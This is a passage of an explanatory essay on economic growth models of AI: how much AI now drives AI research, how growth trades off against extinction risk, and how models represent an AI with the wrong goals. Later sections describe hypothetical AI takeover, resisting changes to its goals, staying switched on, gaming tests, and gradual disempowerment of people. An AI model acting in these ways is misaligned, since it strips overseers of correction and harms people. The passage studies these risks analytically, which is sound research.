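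Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to the scenarios. They asked 10,980 American adults about AI's abilities and use, and the typical answers implied something close to the substantial scenario, though this is better evidence about public expectations than about the economy.

Research contributes very little in any of the three scenarios. The model gives it a share of GDP that does not depend on AI, so AI speeds up research only by making the economy larger. In the extreme scenario, GDP and the research budget are both 32% higher in 2030. With returns of 0.35, a permanent increase of that size would eventually raise the stock of ideas by about 10%, but this takes decades, and by 2030 the stock is only 0.6% higher. New ideas do not make the AI better either, because the user sets its abilities in advance. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that their model therefore cannot produce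 a singularity, and they call its research effects "likely a lower bound".

More than one economist who reviewed a draft thought the model might underestimate how much AI could speed up technological progress, while some reviewers considered the extreme scenario closer to a thought experiment. Others thought the modest scenario already understates what the data show. The model leaves out capable robots, which is largely why Korinek and colleagues stop at 2030.

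*GATE*, Epoch AI's automation model, includes one of the feedback loops that Anthropic's model omits. In *GATE*, companies decide how much to invest in computing. More computing produces more capable AI and runs more copies of it, the AI takes over more tasks, and part of the additional output pays for more computing. *GATE* therefore calculates AI's abilities in 2030, whereas a user of Anthropic's explorer enters them. *GATE* also includes the idea production function, and it makes very rapid investment expensive because chip factories and power plants take time to build. Its forecasts depend on how much computing it takes to automate the hardest tasks, which nobody knows. Korinek and colleagues list *GATE* among the models that readers should compare with their extreme scenario.

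### How much AI research AI does now

AI companies have begun to publish estimates of how much AI contributes to their own research. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. The estimate uses an Epoch AI scale that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. "Leads" is the second-highest level, at which AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. AI led or collaborated with people on more than 90% of the work, but did none of it fully autonomously. Anthropic made the estimate about itself, using a new method and internal records such as Slack messages.

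AI's share of research tasks also differs from its effect on research speed. If 26% of tasks no longer took any of researchers' time, the researchers moved to the remaining tasks, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks was 0.5, research would go about 1.8 times as fast. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), Anthropic wrote in its August 2026 risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the speed had doubled. That is roughly consistent with the 1.8 figure, but the comparison is loose because supervised tasks still take researchers' time and AI also helps with most of the tasks it does not lead.

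Anthropic's other figures are larger and less reliable. By May 2026, its engineers were merging about eight times as much code per day as in 2024, and in a survey of 130 employees, the typical respondent reported about four times the output. Business Standard's *Recursive self-improvement explained* (2026) reports both figures and Anthropic's warning that they probably overstate the gain.

Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief* (2026) reports that Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, credited faster Gemini releases and better performance to advances in recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to develop its successors. He made the claim in a *Financial Times* interview published at the end of November 2026. Xataka's *Gemini 4 ha dado un salto enorme en calidad* adds that he credited investments from six or seven months earlier as well,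 and described no sudden change. Kavukcuoglu gave no figures for the effect and did not explain how Google uses the method, so the claim is hard to assess.

Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, used to cite the share of Google's code that AI generated, at first about 25% and later more than 30%, but no longer considers that share a useful measure. He now points to the four weeks after engineers began using Argon, one of the new Gemini models, when code submissions rose by 30% and reversals of earlier changes fell by a third, according to Mint's *Why Google CEO Sundar Pichai thinks asking 'how much code AI writes'*. Four weeks of code submissions are weak evidence about research, and the figures do not show how much of the change AI caused.

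AI could be contributing a great deal to a laboratory's research even if the laboratory's progress did not speed up. In the idea production function, steady progress requires ever more research effort because the problems keep getting harder. If the human staff grew too slowly to keep up, AI could be supplying the difference. Measuring AI's contribution therefore requires an estimate of how fast progress would have been without it.

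The bottleneck in software development is easier to see outside the AI laboratories. UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases* describes a study by Fiona Chen and James Stratton of Harvard, covering more than 700 software companies from 2021 to March 2026. After companies introduced AI agents, they produced 30% more lines of code, but the rate at which they finished larger pieces of work showed no statistically significant change. Approving a code change took 49% longer, and reviewers asked for corrections nearly twice as often. AI sped up coding, and human review became the bottleneck, as the task models would predict. The data end before the newest agents appeared, and AI left only 23% of the review comments, so review may also be open to automation.

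### Where the two sides disagree

Korinek and Jones have each co-written work on both sides of this disagreement. Korinek co-wrote both the paper with the six-year singularity and the scenarios in which research hardly matters by 2030. Jones helped write those scenarios, the studies of weak links, and the 2019 chapter with its singularities. These works reach different results because they use different numbers in related equations.

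One of these numbers is the return to research in software, λ/β. The loop can sustain itself on a fixed stock of computers if this return is above 1, but requires better chips or more money if it is below 1. The economy-wide value of 0.35 is a poor guide to software because a researcher can copy a software improvement to every machine at once and test it within hours. But sceptics can argue that computing power for experiments has grown fast alongside AI software progress, so the returns to software research may look higher than they are.

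The elasticity of substitution matters within research as well as in production. Software researchers need computers to run experiments. Suppose that thinking and experiments carry equal weight in research and have an elasticity of 0.5. If AI makes thinking unlimited while the number of computers stays fixed, research effort can at most double, and after that ideas get harder to find as usual. This may be the best argument against an explosion in software alone. But better algorithms let researchers do more experiments on the same chips, and Epoch AI estimates that computing capacity is more than doubling every year. Korinek and colleagues see physical tasks as a further limit, because robots would have to take them over.

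The largest disagreement is about how soon machines will take over the remaining human tasks. Jones and Tonetti estimate the pace from the past 70 years, in which each new machine automated a particular kind of work. Their fastest case has growth of 13% by 2040. Bayesian Investor expects at least 30% by then and thinks automation will come earlier than Jones is willing to assume. Coey attributes much of the dispute to how seriously economists take weak links. Optimists think the historical pace is a poor guide to a technology that can learn new tasks without anyone designing a machine for each. The rise in Anthropic's index from under 1% to 26% within six months supports them, but the index covers only one company's research, not hospitals or building sites, and a person still supervised all of that 26%.

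Even if weak links hold back growth, they may not limit the dangers of AI in the same way because, as Jones points out, damage to a single link can break a whole chain. Someone who used a powerful AI to attack the financial system or a virology laboratory could do great harm long before machines could do every job, while growth was still close to 2%.

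## How growth models represent the risk of extinction

The planner's objective multiplies the wellbeing of each future year t by M(t), the probability that people are still alive. Models of dangerous AI differ mainly in how this probability falls. In some, faster growth makes long-run survival more likely, and in others less likely.

### One gamble, a constant hazard or a rising one

The simplest approach is to assume that humanity dies out with some fixed probability when the technology arrives, and faces no further danger from it if it survives. Growiec and Prettner use this approach for an AI that takes over with the wrong goals. It fits a scenario in which people get only one chance to set the AI's goals, because a powerful AI would resist later corrections.

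A constant hazard means that extinction has the same small probability every year. It suits dangers that last as long as some condition does, such as asteroids or nuclear weapons kept ready for launch. Jones's 2023 paper applies it to AI. Each year of using AI to grow faster carries the same risk, and society can stop once it is rich enough.

In the third form, the hazard rises as the economy grows. More wealth and better technology could mean more laboratories able to engineer a virus, more destructive weapons and more AI systems capable of harm. The table shows the probability of survival for a 10% gamble, a constant hazard of 0.1% a year, and a hazard that starts at 0.1% and grows by 2% a year.

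| Years | Single gamble | Constant hazard | Rising hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 99% | 99% |
| 100 | 90% | 90% | 73% |
| 200 | 90% | 82% | 7% |

If the rising hazard never falls, extinction is certain. Leopold Aschenbrenner proposed that wealth could lower it, because richer societies spend more on safety.

### Consumption and safety in the equations

Aschenbrenner (2019), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, a first draft, wrote the yearly hazard as

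m = m₀ × C^p / H^q,

where C is the world's total consumption and H is its total output of safety goods, such as better locks on nuclear weapons or protective equipment in laboratories. The exponent p measures how strongly consumption raises the risk, and q how strongly safety lowers it. His simulation uses 0.4 and 0.3. If the world then doubles both consumption and safety, the hazard rises by 7%, so a society that always spends the same share of its income on safety becomes less safe as it grows. With q larger than p, growth alone would make it safer. Aschenbrenner thought p was probably larger, because risk and the share of output spent on safety both seem to have risen over the past century, but he had no good data on either.

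Aschenbrenner (2020), in *Existential risk and growth*, turned the draft into a working paper with the same main result. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, then replaced the model with a simpler one:

m = m₀ × A^a × x^b.

Here A is the level of technology, which sets the most people could consume, and x is the share of this that they do consume. They give up the rest for safety, either by banning risky products or by paying for things like pandemic detection. In the simulation, a is 1 and b is 2. If technology doubles, the hazard doubles if people consume everything it makes possible, but halves if they keep their old level of consumption. The model assumes b is larger than a, so a society can always make itself safer by putting the gains from new technology into safety.

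### Why risk can rise and then fall

Suppose the planner considers giving up another 1% of consumption. With a relative risk aversion of θ, the cost in present wellbeing is 1% of C × C^(−θ), or C^(1−θ). The benefit is that the hazard falls by b%, which saves b% of m × V, where V is the value of humanity's whole future. The planner gives up consumption until cost and benefit are equal, which leaves a hazard of

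m = C^(1−θ) / (b × V).

If θ is 2, doubling consumption halves the numerator. Wellbeing has a ceiling, so V barely changes once people are rich, and the planner chooses about half the hazard. If θ is 1.5, the hazard falls by 29%. A rich society gains little from slightly more consumption but has just as much to lose by dying out. *Securing posterity*, Aschenbrenner's account for general readers in Works in Progress, gives the example of the last hundred years, over which people came to sacrifice much more to prevent deaths because they grew richer.

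A poor society makes the opposite choice. Its people badly need the consumption and have a less valuable future to protect, so giving up even the first 1% would hurt them more than the added safety would help. They give up nothing, and the hazard rises with technology until they are rich enough to start trading consumption for safety. Risk over time therefore follows an upside-down U, which economists call a Kuznets curve. A 1998 model by Nancy Stokey had produced the same shape for pollution.

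Trammell and Aschenbrenner simulate this with a θ of 1.5, a discount rate of 2% and technology that grows by 2% a year. The simulation starts in about 1949, when a nuclear war between superpowers first became possible. The hazard is about 0.1% a year today and peaks at about 0.18% around 2049, and humanity has a 65% chance of never destroying itself. Trammell and Aschenbrenner chose some of the values to make the curve easy to see, so the date of the peak is not a forecast.

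The hazard declines slowly after its peak, by only 0.4% a year in the long run, so more than nine tenths of the total risk from today onwards comes during the decline. Consumption in this simulation eventually grows by 0.8% a year, although technology would allow 2%, and the share of potential consumption that people give up for safety approaches 100%. Actual spending is far lower. Trammell and Aschenbrenner quote the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that the world spent about $100 million in 2020 specifically on reducing existential risk, the risk of extinction or an equally permanent loss. They consider this far too low as a measure of sacrifice, since it leaves out the consumption that people forgo because of regulation.

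These results hold only if θ is above 1. At exactly 1, the value of the future keeps growing and the hazard falls, but too slowly for the total hazard over time to stay finite. Below 1, the hazard settles at a constant level. Extinction is certain in both cases, even though the planner chooses optimally, because the planner always prefers some extra consumption to the last bit of safety.

### When faster growth lowers total risk

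The total risk is the hazard at each level of technology multiplied by the time humanity spends there, added up over all levels. If technology advances twice as fast, humanity spends half as long at each level. Faster growth therefore lowers the total risk if technology eventually reaches a safe level, even though humanity reaches the most dangerous level sooner.

In the simulation, a sudden ten-year jump in technology would raise the chance of survival from 65% to about 65.7%. Permanently doubling the growth rate would at least halve the total risk, raising the chance of survival to 80% or more. Faster growth also makes the future more valuable, so the planner starts paying for safety at a lower level of technology than before, although the simulation has not yet reached that point.

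Stopping growth would be disastrous in this model, because a hazard that stayed at 0.1% a year would make extinction certain.

In the model, growth lowers the risk largely by leading people to accept severe restrictions sooner, so this is not an argument against regulating dangerous technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner reject the reading that society should never give up much consumption for safety.

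### When wealth does not bring safety

Safety spending may not reduce the risk fast enough to offset the effect of growth. In the 2019 model, population growth enlarges the economy, which raises the risk, but also supplies more researchers, who improve safety. If p exceeds q by too much, the hazard keeps rising even with nearly everyone working on safety. At the low end of published estimates of the returns to research, this would happen with a p of 0.75 and a q slightly below 0.5. Aschenbrenner called this case "surprisingly possible". Stopping growth would not help, because safety technology would also stop improving and the hazard would stay high.

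Poor coordination is a more familiar problem. The models have a single planner, while the real world has rival states and companies. Several readers of an online forum raised this when Aschenbrenner asked for comments on the first draft of *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*. The paper quotes criticism from the researcher Carl Shulman, who argued that the fear of being conquered can drive countries to build dangerous weapons however much their people consume. Getting richer does not remove that fear, so the hazard might never start to fall.

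Currie's draft thesis, *Existential Risk and Growth in AI Races* (2026), models such rivalry directly. If racing raises consumption, the competitors eventually become rich enough to stop, though often later than would be best for everyone. In a race to build powerful AI, teams may invest less in safety than a planner would. Trust between the teams helps, and so does a large lead, because the leading team can then be careful and still win.

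Growth can also speed up dangerous technology more than it speeds up safety. In one example, the hazard of extinction in year t is 10% × A / (1 + t)², where A is the level of dangerous technology and (1 + t)² represents safety knowledge, which accumulates at its own pace. If A grows like the square root of 1 + t, humanity has an 82% chance of surviving forever. If A grows like (1 + t)^1.5, the hazard still falls every year, but so slowly that extinction is eventually certain. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use a hazard of this form to show that their result applies only to a balanced speed-up of everything that affects risk.

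AI may well be an unbalanced case. A commenter on the first draft gave two reasons: safe AI could be harder to build than unsafe AI while receiving less effort, and work on unsafe AI could be easier to divide among many people. If either is true, slower progress gives safety researchers time to catch up.

### A hazard that no one pays to reduce

Growiec and Prettner consider an AI that runs the economy with fixed goals, set before anyone knew that growth was dangerous. It spends nothing on safety, so the hazard never turns down. They make the hazard rise more gently than consumption:

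m(t) = ε × log C(t),

where ε sets the strength of the effect. If consumption starts at 1 and grows at rate g, its logarithm is g × t, so the hazard rises in a straight line. The probability of surviving t years is then e^(−εgt²/2), and adding this up over all years gives the expected survival time:

√(π / (2εg)).

With an ε of 0.001 and growth of 30% a year, humanity survives for about 72 years on average. With growth of 5%, it survives for about 177 years. Making growth six times as fast divides the expected survival time by about 2.4, the square root of six. These figures assume that consumption starts at 1, which is bare subsistence, so they somewhat overstate survival time. If consumption starts at ten times subsistence, Growiec and Prettner's fuller formula gives about 65 years at 30% growth and 139 years at 5%.

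The logarithm makes the risk rise much more slowly. If the hazard started at 0.1% a year and rose in proportion to consumption, growth of 30% a year would give humanity an even chance of dying out within 18 years. With the logarithmic hazard, reaching an even chance would take 68 years.

In another version, the hazard rises with consumption towards a ceiling. With Growiec and Prettner's parameter value, an economy that starts at subsistence and grows by 30% a year faces 2% of the maximum hazard after 20 years and almost all of it after 40. One could therefore infer little about later danger from a long safe period at the start.

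Faster growth shortens humanity's expected survival time in these examples, whereas Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that it improves the odds of survival. The results differ partly because the AI in these examples never devotes resources to safety. The measures also differ, since the examples use expected survival time and Trammell and Aschenbrenner use the probability that humanity avoids catastrophe for ever. If the hazard never falls, that probability is zero at any growth rate, even though faster growth can bring extinction forward by a century. When a forum reader suggested counting expected lives instead, Aschenbrenner replied that futures in which humanity survives for a very long time are worth dramatically more than any future in which catastrophe is inevitable. Someone who cares mainly about the next few generations would prefer to measure expected survival time.

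### Danger from change itself

The main objection to these models is that the danger may come from inventing technologies rather than from having them. *State vs. step risk*, a forum reference page, credits the philosopher Nick Bostrom with distinguishing state risk, which builds up for as long as a situation lasts, from step risk, or transition risk, which comes from moving to a new situation. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn that may contain a black one, a technology that destroys whoever discovers it. Drawing faster brings the black ball sooner but does not change the chance of eventually drawing it.

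The philosopher David Thorstad made a related criticism of the 2020 paper. According to *Summary*, a forum post about his work, he thinks the most worrying risks plausibly come from new technology, whereas in the model they come from consumption. The 2024 version partly addresses this because its hazard rises with technology, but it still assumes that people can lower the hazard by consuming less of what technology offers. This assumption fits a factory that people can close better than it fits a recipe for a virus that anyone can download.

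Trammell and Aschenbrenner also study a hazard that depends on the rate of technological progress raised to a power z. The table shows what happens if that rate doubles and safety policy stays the same.

| z | Hazard per year | Time at each level of technology | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | unchanged | half | half |
| 0.5 | 1.4 times | half | 0.7 times |
| 1 | 2 times | half | unchanged |
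| 2 | 4 times | half | 2 times |

The first row is pure state risk. Bostrom's urn and Jones's AI model both correspond to a z of 1, where the speed of growth doesn't affect the total risk. If experiments are more dangerous when many happen at once, perhaps because nobody has time to learn from the early ones, z is above 1 and faster growth raises the total risk.

A planner who responds to the danger can raise this threshold above 1, because faster progress justifies more safety spending at each moment. This applies only once society is paying for safety, which starts around 2049 in the main simulation. It also depends on safety measures that can cover more experiments at no extra cost. Testing wastewater for new diseases works this way, but protective equipment does not, because every laboratory needs its own.

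If all danger comes from new inventions, which is called transition risk, a world that stops inventing is safe. A forum reader who imagined a 1,000-year halt in growth expected the hazard to drop almost to zero, whereas Aschenbrenner's model keeps it constant. One reply accepted that "experiments that might go wrong" matter, but guessed that most of today's hazard comes from existing dangers such as nuclear stockpiles. On that guess, if today's hazard were 1% per century, stopping growth might lower it only to 0.8%.

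Even so, a low hazard today weakens the case for hurrying. A commenter in *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* pointed out that risk may be low now compared with what lies ahead. Suppose the hazard is 1% per century now, and developing powerful AI carries a 20% risk in total. Humanity could delay AI for about 2,200 years before it had run the same risk. A 50-year pause would lower the chance of survival by about half a percentage point, so it would be worthwhile if it reduced the 20% by much more than that. At today's hazard in the simulation, 0.1% a year, the same pause would lower the chance of survival by about five points. The case for a pause depends heavily on how dangerous the world already is, and on whether people would use the time to make AI safer.

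The latest version of *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) combines both kinds of risk and concludes that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically positive and may easily be high. This rate can be finite if risk rises more than proportionally with the pace of experiments, according to a passage from the paper quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026).

A simple calculation gives an idea of how high the safest growth rate might be. Suppose the hazard is the sum of a constant risk from existing technology and a risk from new experiments that rises with the square of the growth rate. If the two risks are equal at today's growth of 2%, then 2% is the safest rate. If existing technology is four times as dangerous as experiments at today's pace, the safest rate is 4%. For 30% to be the safest rate, existing technology would have to be 225 times as dangerous as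 experiments at today's pace. If the risk from experiments rises with the power of 1.5 instead of the square, existing technology would still have to be about 29 times as dangerous.

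## How growth models represent an AI with the wrong goals

A hazard rate measures how likely extinction is but doesn't include a cause. Growiec and Prettner add one by letting the AI that runs the economy pursue something other than human wellbeing. This requires only a small change to the planner's problem in their model.

### The planner's problem with a different goal

An aligned AI solves the same problem as a human planner. It chooses how much people consume each year, C, to maximise

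∫ e^(−ρt) · u(C(t)) dt, subject to dK/dt = Y − C − δK.

The second equation is the economy's budget, in which δK is the wear on existing machines. Now suppose that the AI cares only about paperclips, a well-known example from Nick Bostrom. It then maximises

∫ e^(−ρt) · u(C†(t)) dt, subject to dK/dt = Y − C† − δK,

where C† is the output of paperclips. Human consumption has vanished from both equations. Everything else is the same, so this AI builds the same machines as the aligned one and automates the same tasks. It gives people nothing, because any energy or metal they used would mean fewer paperclips.

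An AI could harm people without hating them. Growiec and Prettner rely on two of Bostrom's ideas. One is that intelligence can serve any goal, so making an AI more intelligent does not make its goals kinder. The other is that almost any open-ended goal gives an AI reason to gather resources, stay switched on and resist changes to its goals. Both ideas fit an AI that plans far ahead and consistently maximises one thing, as planners do in economic models. Real systems may not behave this consistently. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025), a survey for economists, treats it as an open question how well models of people predict what AI agents do.

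### The probability of doom

Growiec and Prettner attach a probability to each fork in their decision tree. Transformative AI arrives within a chosen period with probability p₁. If it arrives, it takes over with probability p₂. An AI that has taken over is misaligned with probability p₃, and an aligned one fails to be corrigible with probability p₄. Two branches end in extinction or permanent disempowerment, so

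p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄.

If every probability is 0.5, the first branch contributes 12.5% and the second 6.25%, which gives about 19%.

Public estimates of p(doom) run from below 0.01% to above 95%. Growiec and Prettner list several, along with the people who gave them, such as Geoffrey Hinton and Elon Musk, and show four component values that would roughly produce each estimate. The component values are Growiec and Prettner's own illustrations, not the views of the people named. Growiec and Prettner know of no survey that has asked experts for the components.

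Three of these sets show why the components matter. The last three columns follow from the same tree.

| p₁, p₂, p₃, p₄ | p(doom) | Growth explosion under aligned AI | Transformative AI under human control | No transformative AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, 50%, 50%, 50% | 19% | 6% | 25% | 50% |
| 100%, 30%, 30%, 50% | 19.5% | 10.5% | 70% | 0% |
| 100%, 80%, 10%, 10% | 15% | 65% | 20% | 0% |

People who hold these three views would report a similar p(doom), but they expect very different economies and should disagree about what to do. In the first row, guaranteeing that the AI is aligned when it takes over would lower p(doom) only from 19% to 12.5%, because half of the aligned AIs would still be unable to correct a goal that later proved mistaken. Halving the chance of a takeover would halve p(doom) in every row.

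In the formula, even a small misalignment or failure of corrigibility leads to doom, although an AI with fixed goals would do no harm if those goals happened to stay right. So p₃ and p₄ should be the probabilities of a fatal mistake. Using a broader probability, such as the chance that the AI's goals are imperfect in some way, would make the formula overstate the danger.

### Five ways to fail

The paperclip case is the simplest of five failures that Growiec and Prettner describe. The AI is indifferent to people, and people die as soon as it takes over. By then machines can do every job, so the AI doesn't need human workers either.

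The AI's goal can also be too narrow. Suppose people need both C₁ and C₂, but the AI's goal includes only C₁. C₂ might be fresh water, oxygen or a survivable temperature. Providing C₂ uses resources and adds nothing to the AI's goal, so the AI cuts it to the minimum. This may take a long time if the AI cannot yet produce C₁ without C₂. For example, an AI that maximised food production would protect rivers while farms needed them, but could stop once it learned to grow food without fresh water.

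A goal that is too broad includes harmful ways of meeting it. An AI that aims to increase pleasure might hand out a new drug that is blissful and addictive, and one that aims to produce energy might breed bacteria that turn plants into fuel but kill people.

In another case the AI does value human consumption, but rapid growth has side effects that its fixed goals do not cover. This failure causes the hazard that rises with consumption while nobody pays to reduce it. Growiec and Prettner include wars and pollution among these side effects, as well as the possibility that people lose their purpose, their social ties and any control over their lives.

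Finally, the AI might stop working. For instance, it could alter itself to receive its reward without doing anything. People would then depend on machines they could neither run nor repair, and might have to rebuild from a primitive level of technology. Some people could survive, so this failure does not always count as doom.

These failures differ in when the harm becomes visible. An indifferent AI ends human consumption at once. With a narrow target, a wide target or mounting side effects, people might enjoy decades of explosive growth before the harm appeared, and during that time neither output nor living standards would show that the AI was misaligned. Output collapses only if the AI stops working.

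### What happens to the goods an AI leaves out

The claim that the AI cuts an omitted good to its minimum comes from a theorem in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021). The paper studies an AI whose goal includes only some of the goods people value, where all the goods compete for the same limited resources. If the AI settles on a final state, every omitted good is at its lowest possible level in that state. Otherwise, the AI could reduce an omitted good slightly and use the freed resources to increase something in its goal, so it would not yet have settled.

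Their example is a system that recommends videos or posts. People value four things equally: advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the wellbeing of the community. Attention is limited, so the squares of the four amounts can add up to at most 100. Revenue is easy to measure, while community wellbeing is extremely hard to measure. The designers tell the AI to maximise only revenue and engagement. The table follows the AI from an illustrative starting point, assuming that none of the four amounts can fall below zero.

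| | Each included good | Each omitted good | The AI's score | Value to people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Early | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Later | 6.5 | 2.8 | 13 | 18.6 |
| End | 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The AI's score rises throughout. People gain at first, because revenue and engagement were too low, but they end up worse off than at the start. Early success is therefore poor evidence that a goal is safe to pursue without limit.

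In this example the loss is modest because the omitted goods stop at zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that the loss can be arbitrarily large if an omitted good can fall far enough, and if further gains in the other goods take more and more resources or matter less and less. Oxygen and drinkable water are good examples of such omitted goods.

Including every good in the AI's goals would not fully solve the problem. If the AI valued all four goods but gave the first two ten times the weight of the others, the total would end at 15.5, still below where it started. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) builds on the same framework and finds conditions under which an AI that values everything people value can still cause a catastrophe.

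Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer two remedies. The AI could leave every good not mentioned in its goal unchanged, though this is hard to arrange when nobody can list those goods. Or people could check regularly and change the goal. In the example, they would let the AI run until all four goods reached 5 and then stop it. This second remedy works only if the AI wastes nothing, changes the world slowly compared with how fast people react, and does not prevent them from changing the goal. An AI takeover violates the last condition by definition, which is why corrigibility appears separately in the formula for p(doom).

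*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar worry to economic growth. It argues that an advanced AI built in an economy that aims at endless growth would learn to pursue growth, possibly harming humanity. One remedy it proposes is to have AI aim for "enough" instead of the maximum. The theorem would then not apply, because it assumes an AI that never stops optimising. But the claim that AI would learn to pursue growth from the economy around it is weak, because developers train AI systems on particular tasks and on people's ratings, and a company's wish to grow does not automatically become the goal of its product.

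### The same output with less for people

Because the production function has no term for goals, output can grow equally fast whether or not people receive any of it. For example, suppose a fully automated economy produces 100, invests 60 and spends the other 40, and its output grows by 20% a year. It grows at that rate whether an aligned AI spends the 40 on people or an indifferent one spends it on something else. In the two middle rows, people start with the whole 40 and their share then shrinks.

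| Who benefits from the spending | Output after 20 years | Human consumption after 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| People | 3,834 | 1,534 |
| People, with a share that falls by 10% a year | 3,834 | 186 |
| People, with a share that falls by 25% a year | 3,834 | 5 |
| Only the AI's own goal | 3,834 | 0 |

If output grows 20% a year, people become richer as long as their share of it shrinks by less than a sixth each year, so they can lose almost all influence over the economy while their living standards rise.

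Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, put such a partial loss into the budget equation:

dK/dt = Y − C − X − δK.

Here X is a leak, the resources that go to AI work which looks useful but does not serve what people wanted. Its size is

X = (1 − τ)(1 − s)L,

where L is the amount of AI work, τ is how well aligned the AI is, from 0 to 1, and s is the share of its work that people can check. With 1,000 units of AI work, an alignment of 0.8 and half of the work checked, the leak is 100. If AI work grows tenfold and people can check only a fifth of it, the leak rises to 1,600. The equation for capital subtracts this directly from output, so it treats each unit of misdirected work as using up one unit of output, which is a convenient assumption and not an estimate.

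The leak is hard to see because it counts as output. Software that passes every test but contains a hidden flaw earns money until the flaw causes damage. Catalini and colleagues expect the share of work that gets checked to fall by default, because firms automate the routine work that teaches junior staff to become good checkers. Using AI to check AI may not help much, since similar systems tend to miss the same errors. They think a collapse can be avoided if society invests enough in checking and training, in which case the leak stays small and human consumption grows rapidly.

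### Losing control gradually

In a growth model with an AI takeover, people lose control on a particular date. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could instead lose control gradually, even if no AI seeks power. Today's economy serves people largely because it depends on their work and spending. Wages make up about 60% of American GDP and consumer spending about 70%, so people earn most of the money and decide how to spend it. If AI takes over the work, most income no longer goes to workers, and companies have less reason to produce what workers want.

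Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder and a more severe outcome. In relative disempowerment, people stay rich through investments or public payments, but they make a shrinking share of economic decisions. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and many people cannot afford necessities even though the economy is booming by the usual measures. These outcomes correspond roughly to the two middle rows of the table above.

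Even if wages fell to zero, the machines' human owners could still spend the profits on themselves. The economy would then still serve some people, though inequality might be extreme. Kulveit and colleagues reply that owners would hand over investment and purchasing decisions to AI because it decides faster and better. They add that nobody could oversee decisions on that scale, and that some AI systems might in effect own themselves.

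This last possibility could matter a lot because growth compounds. Suppose capital earns 20% a year, people spend half of their income, and self-owning AI systems reinvest everything. People's capital then grows by 10% a year and the AI systems' capital by 20%. If the AI systems start with 1% of all capital, they own half of it after about 53 years. By then people are about 150 times richer than at the start, so few of them may feel that anything has gone wrong.

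Kulveit and colleagues doubt that governments would step in, because states also depend on people for taxes, labour and soldiers, and a state funded by taxes from AI companies has less reason to listen to its citizens. Companies could also use their wealth to influence politics and public opinion.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that this story includes only feedback that makes matters worse. Societies notice what is happening, argue about it and organise against it, and past technologies changed course as a result. He expects serious social conflict over AI, perhaps before the most powerful systems arrive. This is a good reason to doubt that people would lose power smoothly, but it is less clear that resistance would succeed. Strikes and boycotts work because companies need workers and customers, so people have the most leverage early on, when they may see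 little reason to use it.

### Whether explosive growth requires a takeover

Growiec and Prettner rule out a growth explosion without a takeover because they treat high-level human decisions as a bottleneck. How soon the bottleneck matters depends on these decisions' share of the value of production. Suppose the elasticity of substitution between human decisions and everything else is 0.5, and everything else grows by 30% a year. With a starting share of 1%, output rises 12-fold in ten years and 66-fold in twenty, toward a ceiling of 100-fold. With a starting share of 10%, output rises sixfold in ten years and then levels off just below tenfold. In both cases the economy grows by an average of about 20% a year or more for a decade while people still make the key decisions. The argument may hold in the very long run, but it does not rule out a growth explosion that lasts for years under human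 control.

People can also delegate decisions without permanently giving up control. Shareholders, for example, let managers run a company but can still dismiss them. Similarly, an AI could make decisions at machine speed while people kept the power to overrule or replace it. This would not be a takeover, which has to be irreversible. Growiec and Prettner would answer that competition makes such an arrangement unstable. They may be right, but that is a prediction about competition and politics that does not follow from the production function.

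### Danger without a takeover

The decision tree leaves out accidents and misuse, which could cause extinction without a takeover. One could include them by adding the term p₁(1 − p₂)q, where q is the probability that AI under human control leads to extinction.

If all four probabilities are 50%, a q of 4% adds only one percentage point to the p(doom) of 19%. A small q matters far more to optimists. In Growiec and Prettner's most optimistic set of probabilities, p₁ is 50% and the others are 1%, which gives a p(doom) of about 0.01%. A q of 1% would add half a percentage point, making the total about 50 times as large. People who consider a takeover very unlikely therefore cannot rely on the formula to show that AI is safe.

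An AI with the wrong goals can also do harm while people remain formally in charge. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) models companies that give computing capacity to AI agents. Each agent divides this capacity between useful work and a task nobody authorised, such as passing a test without solving the underlying problem. The agent values both the company's profit and its own score on the unauthorised task. The more capacity agents divert to that task, the more likely the whole economy is to lose part of its output.

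Market prices partly restrain the agents. When the agents divert capacity, useful AI work becomes scarce, companies want fewer workers to go with it, and wages fall. Each remaining unit of useful AI work then earns more profit, which draws the agents back to it. But the growing danger of a general loss pushes them away from useful work, because it reduces expected profits but not their test scores. The same economy can therefore settle at a low or a high level of diversion.

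To gauge the size of the problem, Pinter asked leading AI models for plausible parameter values. Their central answers imply relatively little diversion and only one possible outcome, but AI models' opinions about AI are weak evidence. Pinter's model covers only economic losses, not extinction, but it shows that misalignment can be a matter of degree and can respond to prices, whereas the decision tree treats it as yes or no.

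### One AI or many

A single objective function makes sense only if one AI is in charge, or several AIs with the same goal are. Growiec and Prettner expect one AI to dominate eventually, because software can be copied for free and a better system can use its lead to improve faster.

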